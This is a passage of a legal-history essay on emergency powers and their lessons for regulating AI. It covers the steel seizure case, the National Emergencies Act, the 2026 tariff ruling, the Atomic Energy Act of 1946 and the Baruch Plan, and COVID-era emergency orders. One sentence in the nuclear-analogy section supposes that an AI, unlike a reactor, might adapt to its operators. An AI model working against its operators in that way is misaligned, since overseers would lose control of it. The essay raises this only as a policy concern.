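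Jackson placed the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had provided other procedures for such cases and Truman had used none of them. The data centre case would be harder to classify. Several bills on AI shutdowns are before Congress, but a bill that stalls in committee is less clear evidence of what Congress wants than the 1947 vote was. The company would point to older statutes that give the government other procedures, and the government would reply that their drafters never considered AI.

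Jackson's test settles which branch may act, but it offers little protection against a measure that both branches support. Clark listed *Korematsu* among the cases in which Congress had expressly authorised what the president did. The removal of Japanese Americans therefore had much stronger legal authority under Jackson's test than the steel seizure, although it did far more harm.

Jackson also had a wider reason for distrusting emergency powers. He suspected that the framers had left them out of the Constitution partly because such powers "would tend to kindle emergencies". Citing Rossiter, he noted that German governments under the Weimar constitution had suspended rights more than 250 times in 13 years. He concluded from this and from British and French practice that emergency powers are compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controls them. He thought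 Congress could grant them quickly enough, and the Attorney General had in 1939 listed 99 statutes that already granted such powers. But he warned that no court could keep power in the hands of a Congress that failed to act in time.

### The dissent, and what followed

Chief Justice Fred Vinson, writing for the three dissenters, began with the military's need for steel. The Secretary of Defense had sworn, and nobody had disputed, that one form of steel went largely into military equipment and that over a third of another went into ammunition, most of it bound for Korea. Vinson then listed earlier presidents who had acted without waiting for Congress. Lincoln took over railway and telegraph lines near Washington without a statute, and Congress confirmed the power months later. In 1941, before the United States entered the war, Roosevelt seized an aircraft plant in California to end a strike.

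Jackson had defended that last seizure as Attorney General. He replied in 1952 that the aircraft company had government contracts and had virtually consented. He also said he would not let his earlier advocacy bind him as a judge.

Vinson's best argument was that Truman had acted to preserve two programmes Congress had ordered, weapons production and price controls. A strike would have ruined the first, and a large price rise would have ruined the second. Truman told Congress about the seizure within hours and promised to accept whatever it decided. Vinson compared this to a court order that freezes a situation until judges can rule on it, and he mocked the majority for reducing the president to a "messenger-boy".

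That is a strong defence of Truman, but a weaker one of the power he claimed. By June Congress had not acted, and Vinson treated its inaction as leaving the seizure in place. If inaction is enough, a president can seize property first and leave his opponents to assemble a majority against him. A later president who had not promised to accept Congress's decision could also veto a bill ordering him to stop.

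After the ruling the government returned the mills and the workers walked out. Truman asked Congress to authorize a seizure, but Congress urged him to use the Taft-Hartley Act instead, and he refused. The strike ended in late July after 53 days, with a pay settlement near the Board's terms and a price increase for the companies. Steel ran short and some factories cut production, but the shortage built up over weeks and the front in Korea held. Truman was right that a long strike would be damaging. His claim that any stoppage would put the country in immediate peril looks exaggerated in hindsight, but a judge had no good way to test it in May.

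### Congress writes rules for emergencies

Truman's order relied partly on a national emergency he had proclaimed in December 1950, after China entered the Korean War. A Senate committee formed in 1973 found that it was still in force, along with two emergencies declared by President Nixon and one that Roosevelt had declared over the banks in 1933, according to Becky Little on the History Channel's website. Congress ended all four in the National Emergencies Act of 1976.

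Under that Act, a president must announce an emergency publicly, and it lapses after a year unless he renews it. The Act itself grants no powers, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains. A declaration lets the president use about 150 powers in other statutes, by the count reported in WBHM's *Trump is invoking emergency powers at a record rate*. No law defines "emergency", so in practice the president decides whether there is one.

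The most important of those other statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977. It applies to an "unusual and extraordinary" threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy that comes largely from abroad. Once the president has declared an emergency over such a threat, he may investigate, block, regulate or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreign country or its nationals have an interest. Truman could not have used such a law against the steelmakers, because the dispute was between American companies and American workers. The Act would apply to the Ohio data centre only if the threat came largely from abroad and a foreign country or its nationals had an interest in the property.

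Congress wanted the final say over emergencies, so the 1976 Act originally let the two houses end one by a resolution that did not need the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), a case about a student whom the House of Representatives wanted deported, the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot change anyone's legal position without passing a measure through both houses and sending it to the president, who may veto it. In 1985 Congress amended the Act to require the same procedure for ending an emergency.

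The effect appeared in 2019, when both houses voted to end President Trump's emergency at the Mexican border. He vetoed the resolution, and the House vote to override him, 248 to 181, fell 38 votes short of the two-thirds it needed. Ackerman wanted a minority to be able to end an emergency, but since *Chadha* a president with the support of only a little more than a third of one house can keep one going for as long as he holds office.

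Annual expiry has also proved a weak limit, because the president alone decides whether to renew an emergency. The Preamble puts the number of national emergencies at 48, though this changes as presidents declare new ones or let old ones lapse. The emergency over Iranian property that President Carter declared in November 1979 is still in force and was last renewed in November 2025, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026). Diamond (2026), in *One Emergency After Another*, argues that Trump has gone further than his predecessors and that Congress and the courts must restrain him. Under the proposed ARTICLE ONE Act, an emergency would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it.

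### The tariff case

The courts did restrain Trump in one large matter, his tariffs. In 2025 he declared emergencies over drug smuggling and trade deficits, and used the 1977 Act to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The total rate on most Chinese goods reached 145 per cent at one point. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held by six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise any tariffs.

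Chief Justice John Roberts started from the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to tax. The government conceded that a president has no tariff power of his own in peacetime, so it had to find that power in the words "regulate" and "importation" in the Act. Roberts observed that the Act's long list of powers includes no taxes or duties, and that no president had claimed a tariff power under it in almost fifty years. The power to "regulate" also covers exports, which the Constitution forbids the government to tax, so the government's reading would have made the Act partly unconstitutional. Defenders of the tariffs argued that a power to ban imports must include the milder step of taxing them. The majority replied that a tax differs in kind because it raises revenue.

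The six justices disagreed about how suspicious courts should be of emergency claims in general. Roberts and two others relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires a president who claims a power of great economic and political importance to point to clear authorisation from Congress, and they saw no exception for emergency laws. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case. The stricter rule therefore lacks a majority, but a president who stretched an old statute to cover AI could expect at least three justices to apply it.

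The ruling leaves the listed powers intact, so a president can still block or prohibit foreign dealings under the 1977 Act. In both cases the Court decided what the law allowed the president to do about the emergency, which judges can determine without secret intelligence or expert forecasts. It did not decide whether the emergency was real, so neither decision would much help a company that wanted a court to find that its product was not dangerous.

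## The government monopoly on atomic energy after 1946

Six years before the steel seizure, Congress put a whole industry into government hands. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and gave it the country's atomic bombs and nearly everything needed to make them. President Truman signed the Act on 1 August 1946, almost a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The Commission's powers had grown out of a wartime emergency, but they had no sunset clause. Under the test that Justice Jackson set out in the steel case, the government's authority was at its strongest because Congress had granted it expressly.

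### Ownership and compensation

The Act dealt mainly with fissile material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, which every atomic bomb needs. All of it became the Commission's property, including any produced later, though universities could borrow some for research. Only the Commission could own a plant that produced it, apart from research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Uranium ore could stay in private hands, but the owner needed a licence to sell it once it was mined, and officials could inspect a deposit without the owner's consent.

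The Commission had to pay for what it took, and it set the price. An owner who thought the price too low received half of it at once and could sue for the rest. If the Commission valued some material at $100,000 and a court later put it at $150,000, the owner would get $50,000 at first and $100,000 after the trial. The steel companies had no such assurance in 1952. The rule cost the government little, because most of what the Commission acquired came from the Manhattan Project, the army's wartime bomb programme, which had been government-owned from the start.

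The Act treated inventors somewhat worse. It revoked existing patents on inventions useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material, with compensation, and allowed no new ones. Anyone who invented something useful for either purpose had to report it, normally within 60 days, and could then ask for an award but had no right to one. Inventors kept their patents on peaceful uses, but the Commission could license others to use those inventions for a reasonable royalty.

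A Patent Compensation Board of two or more Commission employees considered the inventors' claims, so the agency that took an invention also decided what it was worth. A federal court could review awards and royalties, but it had to accept the Commission's findings of fact if substantial evidence supported them. Congress later narrowed the patent ban. The current law, which OpenJurist reproduces, denies patents only to inventions useful solely in atomic weapons.

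### Promoter and regulator

The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent, and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A committee from the War and Navy Departments advised on military matters and could take disagreements to the president. The Commission could make bombs only with his express consent, which he had to renew at least once a year.

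Congress supervised the Commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five from either house belonging to the same party. The Commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every bill on atomic energy went to it. Under most emergency powers, legislators struggle to supervise work that is kept secret from them, and the committee was a good solution. But the rest of Congress had to rely on the committee's account of what it learned, and the committee became as keen on nuclear power as the agency it supervised. Ackerman's oversight committees, where the opposition has most of the seats, would at least have had a reason to look for mistakes.

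The Commission also had two conflicting duties. The Act directed it to encourage research and to supply material for it as widely as possible, but only authorised it to make whatever safety rules it thought "necessary or desirable". The conflict mattered less while the Commission owned almost everything it regulated. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1954*, still in force with many amendments, let private companies build and run reactors under licence. The Commission now had to build up an industry that each strict rule made more expensive.

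By the 1960s critics were complaining that the Commission's rules on radiation and reactor safety were too weak. In 1971 a federal appeals court held, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs power station in Maryland, that the Commission's reading of the environmental law made "a mockery" of it. Congress abolished the Commission in 1974, giving safety and licensing to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and research and weapons to a separate agency. The drafters of 1946 had some excuse for combining the two duties, because there was no private industry to regulate and few people outside the government programme understood the technology. Their successors had less excuse for keeping them together in 1954, when they invited private companies in.

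The government gave up its ownership in stages. After 1954 companies could own reactors, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them. In 1964 Congress let them own the fuel as well. The opening section of the 1946 Act had already stated that any legislation would need revision as people learned more. The Act also required the Commission to report to Congress on the likely social, political, economic and international effects of an industrial use before licensing it, and then to wait 90 days while Congress was in session.

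These provisions helped, but the monopoly shrank mainly because American companies wanted to build power stations and other countries were already building theirs. No comparable group opposed the secrecy rules, which remained in force after the Commission was abolished.

### Secret from the moment of creation

Information ordinarily becomes secret when an official classifies it. The 1946 Act created a category called restricted data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, and using that material to generate power. Such data was "born secret", as lawyers call it, meaning that it was secret from the moment it came into existence until the Commission decided that publication was safe. The rule applied whoever created the data, even a physicist who worked out part of a bomb design at home from library books.

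Disclosing restricted data with intent to injure the United States or help a foreign country carried up to 20 years in prison. If the person intended to injure the United States, a court could impose death or life imprisonment, but only if the jury recommended it. Someone who only had "reason to believe" that the data would be used to injure the United States or help a foreign country faced up to 10 years.

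The rule about juries did not apply to Julius and Ethel Rosenberg, because prosecutors had charged them under the older Espionage Act, which left the sentence to the judge. He sentenced them to death for conspiring to pass atomic secrets to the Soviet Union. In June 1953 the Supreme Court held that the 1946 Act had not displaced the older law's penalty, and the government executed them the same day.

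The secrecy rules affected far more people through security clearances. Except for wartime staff and in emergencies, nobody could work for the Commission or see restricted data under one of its contracts until the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had reported on their "character, associations, and loyalty". J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first bombs, chaired the Commission's scientific advisory committee when it advised against a crash programme to develop the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The Commission suspended his clearance in December 1953, citing his past links with Communists and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb.

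A three-man board heard Oppenheimer's case over several weeks in the spring of 1954. The Commission's lawyer had read FBI files that Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see, and the FBI had been listening to his conversations with them. The board found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. The commissioners agreed by four to one, a day before his contract as a consultant ran out. In 2022 the Secretary of Energy vacated the decision, saying the Commission had broken its own rules.

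The government had to decide whom to trust with bomb designs, and Soviet agents had worked inside the Manhattan Project. But there was little reason to hurry when the contract had one day left, and other scientists learned from the public outcome what could happen to them if they disagreed. The monopoly made the sanction harsher, because an American weapons physicist without a clearance had no other employer to turn to, while an engineer who falls out with one company can usually join another.

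### The *Progressive* case

In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, sent the Department of Energy an article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical details. By then the department had inherited the Commission's powers over restricted data. Howard Morland, the author, said all his information came from unclassified sources. Officials replied that the article contained restricted data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The editors refused, and the government sued.

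Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication on 9 March and issued a longer-lasting injunction on 26 March. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), Warren acknowledged that, as far as he knew, no American court had ever restrained a publication in this way. He found that the article brought together concepts missing from the public literature and could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building the bomb requires a large industry and many skilled scientists.

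Warren then compared the two mistakes he might make, relying on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that, whereas wrongly ruling against the government might lead to irreversible "thermonuclear annihilation".

This reasoning is attractive, but it restrains the government only if the court also tests how likely the catastrophe is. Warren's findings about how the article might speed up a foreign programme rested on sworn statements from experts who contradicted one another, and he declined to appoint his own panel because he thought it would only add more opinions. He had better reasons for distinguishing the article from the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and which no specific statute forbade anyone to publish.

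The injunction lasted about six months. MTSU's First Amendment encyclopedia entry, *United States v. Progressive Inc.*, describes how it failed. The magazine asked Warren to lift it, but his reply was classified and the defendants could not get permission to read it. Physicists at a government laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources for the supposed secret. The department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. In September another newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter about the bomb by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher. The Justice Department dropped the case a day later, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. The magazine published its article in November.

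An appeals court set aside the injunction without deciding whether the government may treat privately produced information as secret from the moment it is created, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on the question. There is no public evidence that the article helped any country build a bomb, though such evidence would be hard to find. The injunction failed to keep the secret because other people could read the same public sources and reach the same conclusions.

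### The failed plan for an international monopoly

American officials knew in 1946 that a domestic law could not stop other countries from building the bomb. A committee under Dean Acheson, then under secretary of state, asked a board led by David Lilienthal to propose a system of international control. Oppenheimer was the board's most prominent scientist. The State Department published the proposal as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

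The report found "no prospect for security" in a ban that depended on inspection and other police methods, as HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes it. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors in a national plant would have to work out what its owners intended. The report therefore proposed that an international authority run all the dangerous activities itself. A country caught operating such a plant would then be breaking the agreement whatever its reasons, and other countries would have some warning.

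Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented the American plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, describing it as a choice "between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams 2005, Carnegie Endowment). The Acheson-Lilienthal Report had relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. Baruch added penalties for violators and wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing them.

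The two sides also disagreed about the order of events. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, so the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the weapon. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first, which would have required the United States to give up its advantage before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

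In December the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept it from going further. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, reports that a Soviet scientific adviser had warned in October that his country's position looked weak because it seemed to reject all verification. Stalin soon approved a proposal for inspections, but in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who presented the Soviet plan, was certain forty years later that Stalin would not have given up that bomb and knew Truman would not give up his.

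A fairer American offer might therefore have failed too. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, conclude that there were more than enough causes for the plan to fail, and that the American administration had lost hope by the middle of 1946. The Act that Truman signed that August provided that any later international agreement would override it, but it forbade sharing information on industrial uses with any other country until Congress found international safeguards effective. The ban included Britain, which had joined the Manhattan Project as a junior partner and went on to build its own bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

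The UN commission closed in 1952. In 1957 governments founded the International Atomic Energy Agency, a much weaker body that some people now propose as a model for AI. The blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (Signore Galilei, 2026) applies this history to AI and concludes that limited and targeted enforcement may be more feasible than one powerful monopoly.

### How far the analogy with AI holds

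Supporters of the analogy between AI and nuclear technology usually start from the scale of the possible harm. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The similarities they most often cite are that both technologies have civilian and military uses, began in scientific breakthroughs and matter greatly to rival states. These similarities are good reasons to want strong control, but they do not show that the methods of 1946 would achieve it.

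Those methods depended on scarce material. Making plutonium or enriched uranium took enormous plants, so a government that owned the plants and the material could let some knowledge circulate. The Commission could also recall material from a laboratory that broke its safety rules. No one can do this with a model's weights once many people have downloaded them, and *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that models "spread cheaply once weights are released".

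Advanced chips are the closest equivalent to uranium, since only a few companies can make them and training a frontier model takes many. Hatz's review includes work by Mauricio Baker, who thinks governments could verify an AI treaty about as well as some nuclear treaties if they focused on hardware and prepared early. Girish Sastry and colleagues, also in the review, favour controlling chips but admit that chips are harder to detect than radioactive material and that released model weights can undermine the controls. A monopoly on large computing centres could therefore delay the next dangerous model but would do little about one already released.

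Another difference, which Zaidi and Dafoe note, is that governments funded and controlled nuclear technology in its first decades, while private companies have led the development of AI. In 1946 Congress mostly transferred property from the army to the Commission. An equivalent law today would have to take models and data centres from companies that built them with their investors' money, or forbid the companies to use them. The compensation rule would still be fair, but following it would cost much more.

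Atomic energy had few uses in 1946 and nobody depended on it for electricity, so Congress could require a report and a 90-day wait before each new industrial use. A similar rule for AI would delay uses in hospitals, software firms and schools that have nothing to do with catastrophe. Lawmakers could limit the rule to a few dangerous capabilities, such as help with designing weapons, but they would have to separate those from the rest of a general-purpose model.

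Hiroshima had also shown everyone what the bomb could do. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that AI's accident risks are harder to see and depend more on theory. They add two differences that strengthen the case for controlling AI. Its accidents may be harder to manage than those of a bomb or a power station, because AI, unlike a reactor, might adapt to its operators. And a country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from having more, while further progress in AI has no obvious point at which it would stop being useful to a rival. The need for control could therefore be greater than in 1946, even though the tools for achieving it are weaker.

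Mark and Scher also suggest classifying dangerous AI research, with the Atomic Energy Act as the precedent, though they accept that courts would treat this as a prior restraint. Secrecy has sometimes worked. In 1940 physicists in the United States withheld a finding that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists reached the opposite conclusion from faulty measurements and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But the philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz reviews, stresses how much Soviet spies still learned from the Manhattan Project. AI research has always been more open and international than bomb design, and anyone who tried to do what Morland did would have many more public sources.

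Hatz defends the analogy on different grounds, arguing that even if it doesn't supply a template, it gives people concepts for thinking about rivalry, helps them avoid methods that failed, and makes radical proposals easier to discuss. This is a sensible reason to study nuclear history, but a much weaker one for copying the Atomic Energy Commission, since a precedent can be instructive mainly because it would not work again. Lawmakers could still borrow the parts of the 1946 Act that never depended on scarce uranium, such as paying owners half their compensation at once and letting them sue for more, or giving a standing committee of legislators full access to secret work. It would be better to have one agency regulate the technology and another promote it.

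## Emergency rule during the COVID-19 pandemic

Governments used emergency powers on a far larger scale in 2020 than in any of the earlier cases, and what they did with those powers afterwards is unusually well documented. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021) report in *This time is different* that 99 governments, about half of the world's, had declared a state of emergency over COVID-19 by 10 May 2020. In the thirty years to 2014, at least 137 countries had declared one for any reason. The virus reached nearly every country within a few months, so researchers can compare how well different constitutions worked under the same danger and whether the emergency powers ended when it receded.

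### Governors and their time limits

In the United States, governors issued most of the orders that closed businesses and kept people at home. Declaring an emergency gives a governor additional powers under state law, which in many states include suspending regulations, restricting movement and commandeering private property. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that legislators wrote many of these laws with floods, fires and enemy attacks in mind. It is much harder to tell when a pandemic has ended than when a flood has.

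Michigan had two emergency-powers laws. Under a 1976 act, a declaration ended after 28 days unless the legislature extended it. Powers under a 1945 act lasted until the governor declared the emergency over. Governor Gretchen Whitmer invoked both on 10 March 2020, and within two weeks she had banned non-essential medical procedures and ordered residents to stay at home. On 1 April she asked the legislature for a 70-day extension, and it extended the emergency to the end of the month. On 30 April she ended the emergency under the 1976 act, immediately declared it again, and announced that the emergency under the 1945 act was still in force.

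Several clinics and a patient waiting for a knee replacement sued. In the Michigan Supreme Court's *In re Certified Questions from the United States District Court* (2020), all seven justices held that Whitmer could not restart the 28 days by declaring the same emergency again. The court also struck down the 1945 act, by four votes to three. Justice Stephen Markman reasoned that the wider and longer-lasting a delegated power is, the more precisely the legislature must say how to use it. The act required only that orders be "reasonable" and "necessary", which he thought gave a governor no real guidance.

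Chief Justice Bridget McCormack argued in dissent that courts had struck down delegations of legislative power only when a statute contained no standards, and that the 1945 act's standards were as precise as the subject permitted. She was probably right that legislators cannot describe in advance what an unknown emergency will require. But they can set an end date without knowing anything about the emergency, and the 1945 act did not set one.

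An opinion article in Bridge Michigan criticized the ruling, noting that the act had stood for 75 years and that nearly every state has a similar law. The Michigan Supreme Court refused to delay the ruling's effect, but residents noticed little change at first because the state health department reissued many of the restrictions within days, using its standing powers under a public health law. The legislature repealed the 1945 act the following year.

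In Pennsylvania an emergency declaration lasted up to 90 days, and the governor could renew it alone as often as he liked. The legislature voted in June 2020 to end Governor Tom Wolf's declaration, but the state's supreme court held that he could veto the resolution, much as a president can under *Chadha*. In May 2021 voters narrowly approved two changes to the state constitution. A declaration now lapses after 21 days unless the legislature extends it, and the legislature can end one without the governor's consent. The legislature ended the pandemic emergency that June. In August it declined to extend another emergency, over opioid overdoses, which Wolf had been renewing since 2018.

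Kentucky limited its governor's emergency powers to 30 days and Ohio to 90, both over the governor's veto. The Cato Institute calls such reforms "reactive and unnecessarily partisan" because they came after governors had used the powers. It wants limits on AI emergency powers set in advance. The charge of partisanship is fair for Michigan, Pennsylvania and Kentucky, where Republican legislators were restraining Democratic governors, but Ohio's governor was also a Republican.

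Some declarations outlasted most of the restrictions imposed under them. California's ran from March 2020 to February 2023, although the governor had lifted most of his orders well before then. The national emergency ended in April 2023, when President Biden signed a congressional resolution that he had opposed. He had planned to end the emergency a month later. A declaration with few orders under it does little direct harm, but it lets the executive bring restrictions back without anyone else's approval.

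### From *Jacobson* to *Cuomo*

Judges who reviewed the first orders turned to *Jacobson v. Massachusetts*, a 1905 Supreme Court decision. The city of Cambridge had required residents to be vaccinated against smallpox, and a pastor named Henning Jacobson was fined $5 for refusing. The Court upheld the requirement by seven to two. Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic, and that judges should intervene only if a measure has no "real or substantial relation" to public health or plainly invades a constitutional right.

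In May 2020 the Supreme Court voted five to four not to block California's limits on church attendance. Chief Justice Roberts cited *Jacobson* and argued that elected officials need wide latitude while the science is uncertain. He also noted that the state had placed similar or stricter limits on concerts and other events where people sit close together for a long time.

In November the Court again split five to four, but this time ruled against the state, in *Roman Catholic Diocese of Brooklyn v. Cuomo*. New York's governor had capped attendance at religious services at ten people in the worst-affected zones and 25 in the next tier, even in churches with room for hundreds. Businesses he considered essential could admit as many people as they liked. The majority held that the rule probably violated religious freedom, because it treated places of worship worse than shops and was stricter than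 the danger required. "Even in a pandemic," it wrote, "the Constitution cannot be put away and forgotten." Justice Neil Gorsuch added that *Jacobson* concerned a small fine and a different right, and did not justify suspending ordinary review.

Roberts dissented because he saw no need for the Court to act when the governor had already relaxed the limits on these congregations. The majority answered that the governor could reimpose them at any time. Three other dissenters thought the Court should have deferred to medical experts.

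The change came partly because Justice Amy Coney Barrett replaced Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg that autumn. Deference was also harder to defend by November, because officials who had barely known in March how the virus spread had since had eight months to draw finer distinctions. The ruling is close to what Rytter recommends, since the Court accepted that the danger was real and asked whether the rule treated similar gatherings alike. Abiri and Guidi are harsher on the judges of the period, who they argue "reacted incoherently and ineffectively" because they had no doctrine suited to a pandemic.

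The courts' closer review mainly helped people whose religious freedom was at stake. When gym owners challenged closures, courts still applied the test for economic regulation, which is lenient toward the government, and the owners usually lost.

### Closed businesses and unpaid rent

Business owners who sought compensation also usually lost. In April 2020 Pennsylvania's supreme court upheld the closure of businesses that the governor had not listed as "life-sustaining". It ruled that the closure was not a taking because it was temporary and meant to save lives. When a rule limits how owners use their property without letting anyone else occupy it, courts generally weigh the owner's loss and reasonable expectations against the character of the government's action. Owners seldom win under that test. Congress shifted some of the loss to taxpayers by lending businesses about $800 billion and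 later forgiving most of it, though no court had required this.

Landlords have had more success. On 4 September 2020 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, banned evictions for unpaid rent across most of the country, though tenants still owed the rent. The CDC relied on a 1944 law that lets it make rules to stop disease spreading between states, reasoning that evicted people would crowd into shelters and relatives' homes. The order was due to expire at the end of the year, but Congress extended it by a month and the CDC then extended it several more times, eventually to October 2021.

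A study by Leifheit and colleagues (2021) gives the policy some support. It compared states that let their own eviction bans lapse in 2020 with states that kept them, and attributed about 10,700 additional deaths to the lapses. But states that ended their bans early may have relaxed other precautions at the same time, which is difficult to adjust for.

In August 2021, after the CDC's eviction ban had been in force for most of a year, the Supreme Court voted six to three to let a lower court's ruling against the agency take effect, finding that the landlords were "virtually certain" to win. The law gave fumigation and pest extermination as examples of what the agency could do, and the majority did not believe Congress had meant to authorise a national ban on evictions. As in the steel and tariff cases, the Court based its decision on the statute and did not have to judge the danger.

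Landlords had meanwhile sued for compensation. The government replied that the CDC's order could not commit the Treasury to pay because the agency had exceeded its powers. In *Darby Development Company, Inc. v. United States* (2024), the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument by two to one. It held that the government can be liable for an agency's unlawful action if the agency acted in good faith and within its normal duties, and Congress had not forbidden the action. Otherwise officials could occupy someone's property, fight the owner in court for months, and then refuse to pay on the grounds that the occupation was unauthorized.

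That partly resolves Justice Black's doubt in the steel case about whether owners could recover anything for an unlawful seizure. The steel companies might still have lost a claim for compensation under the new rule, because Congress had considered and rejected a general power of seizure.

The court also held that what the landlords alleged would amount to a physical taking. It relied on *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), in which the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by making them let union organisers onto it. When the government forces an owner to let someone in or keep someone there, the owner does not have to satisfy the balancing test under which most claims over closures fail.

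*Darby* decided only that the landlords could pursue their claim. The dissenting judge warned that the bill could exceed $50 billion. In June 2025 the full court voted seven to three against rehearing the case, and that November the government let its deadline for seeking Supreme Court review pass, according to *DOJ Abandons Effort to Reverse Industry's Moratorium Lawsuit Win* (Poist, 2025), an account from a landlords' association that had helped start the suit. The remaining question was how much each landlord should receive. Congress had already voted more than $46 billion in rental aid, and the Federal Circuit remarked that there might have been little to sue over if the money had reached the landlords who were owed rent.

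A restaurant owner who went bankrupt during a closure will probably get no compensation, while a landlord may recover a year's rent. The size of their losses has little to do with this difference. A company ordered to switch off an AI model would be in a position like the restaurant owner's. If officials occupied its data centre instead, its claim would be more like the landlord's.

### What the comparative studies can show

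Lührmann and Rooney's *Autocratization by Decree* (2020) examined 60 democracies from 1974 to 2016 and found that they were 75 per cent more likely to decline under a state of emergency. If a democracy had a hypothetical 4 per cent chance of starting to decline in a given period, that chance would be 7 per cent under a state of emergency. An earlier version of the paper, *When Democracy has a Fever* (2019), also covered 60 democracies over the same years but put the increase at 59 per cent. The direction of the finding therefore seems more reliable than its size.

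It is also unclear how much of the decline the emergencies caused. A leader who already wants to weaken the courts has good reason to declare an emergency, and a war or a revolt can produce both an emergency and a decline. The 2019 version acknowledges that emergencies may be a symptom of democratic decline as well as something that speeds it up.

Bjørnskov and Voigt score constitutions on how easily the executive can declare an emergency and how much power it gains by doing so. Countries where declaring an emergency is easy do so more often, and they conclude that such political incentives largely explain which countries declared one in early 2020. They also find that many governments used the pandemic as a pretext to restrict the press.

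Counting declarations of emergency misses some of the most sweeping measures. Argentina's president issued about 50 emergency decrees without declaring a state of emergency, and India locked down the whole country by decree without involving parliament. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy, a British body that supports parliaments abroad, therefore warns against treating a declaration as evidence of abuse. A formal declaration may bring time limits and votes that a decree avoids.

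Bjørnskov and Voigt (2022), *Emergencies*, found that more people die in natural disasters of similar severity in countries whose constitutions give the executive more emergency power. They suggest that governments use disasters to strengthen themselves. That may be so, but the correlation could also arise because countries that grant such powers have worse buildings or weaker local government.

*Unconstitutional States of Emergency* (Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali 2022) examined 853 emergency declarations and judged 115 of them unlawful, with autocracies more likely to break the law. For the pandemic, however, *Covid and the Constitution* (Bjørnskov and Voigt 2026) found that unlawful emergencies were substantially more likely in democracies, and that countries with a stronger rule of law were also at higher risk. This may be because governments bound by more rules are more likely to break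 one when they act in a hurry.

The most detailed data on the pandemic come from V-Dem, a Swedish institute that measures democracy. *Pandemic backsliding* (Edgell, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2021) scores 144 countries on seven kinds of violation, including discrimination, police violence, measures with no end date, and curbs on legislatures and the media. It does not count lockdowns as violations unless they were indefinite, disproportionate, discriminatory or abusively enforced. A country can receive up to three points for each of six kinds of violation and up to two for measures with no time limit, and its index score is its total divided by the maximum of 20. A country with the worst marks for media restrictions and time limits, and no other violations, would score 5 out of 20, or 0.25.

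Violations were common at first and then declined. *Pandemic Backsliding* (Kolvani, Lundstedt and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up brief, found that only 13 of the 144 governments committed no violations between March 2020 and June 2021. Over that period the average score fell from 0.24 to 0.18, and the number of countries with major violations in a given quarter fell from 37 to 19. Courts sometimes restrained governments. Malawi's blocked a national lockdown because the president had bypassed the legislature, but El Salvador's president defied three rulings against arbitrary detention and later had the judges removed. Restrictions on the media were the most frequent violation, though some of these scores reflect the general state of press freedom, which was already poor in many countries before the pandemic.

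Edgell and colleagues found no relationship between a country's score on the index and its reported deaths. This is good evidence against leaders' claims that jailing journalists or sidelining parliament would save lives. Governments that control the press can also hide deaths, which weakens the evidence, but the result was similar in the smaller group of countries with estimates of excess mortality. The index leaves out ordinary lockdowns, so the finding does not show that emergency restrictions were useless.

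### What fast action achieved, and which powers lapsed

The best defence of the early orders is that infections were doubling every few days, so delay led to more deaths. Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) estimated that acting one week sooner would have prevented more than 30,000 deaths in the United States by early May. Flaxman and colleagues (2020) credited restrictions in eleven European countries with averting about three million deaths over the same months. Critics of the European figure object that people were already staying at home out of fear, so the model attributes some of the effect of their voluntary caution to government restrictions. The true number is probably lower, but even a small fraction of three million would be a large benefit from orders that a legislature might have debated for weeks.

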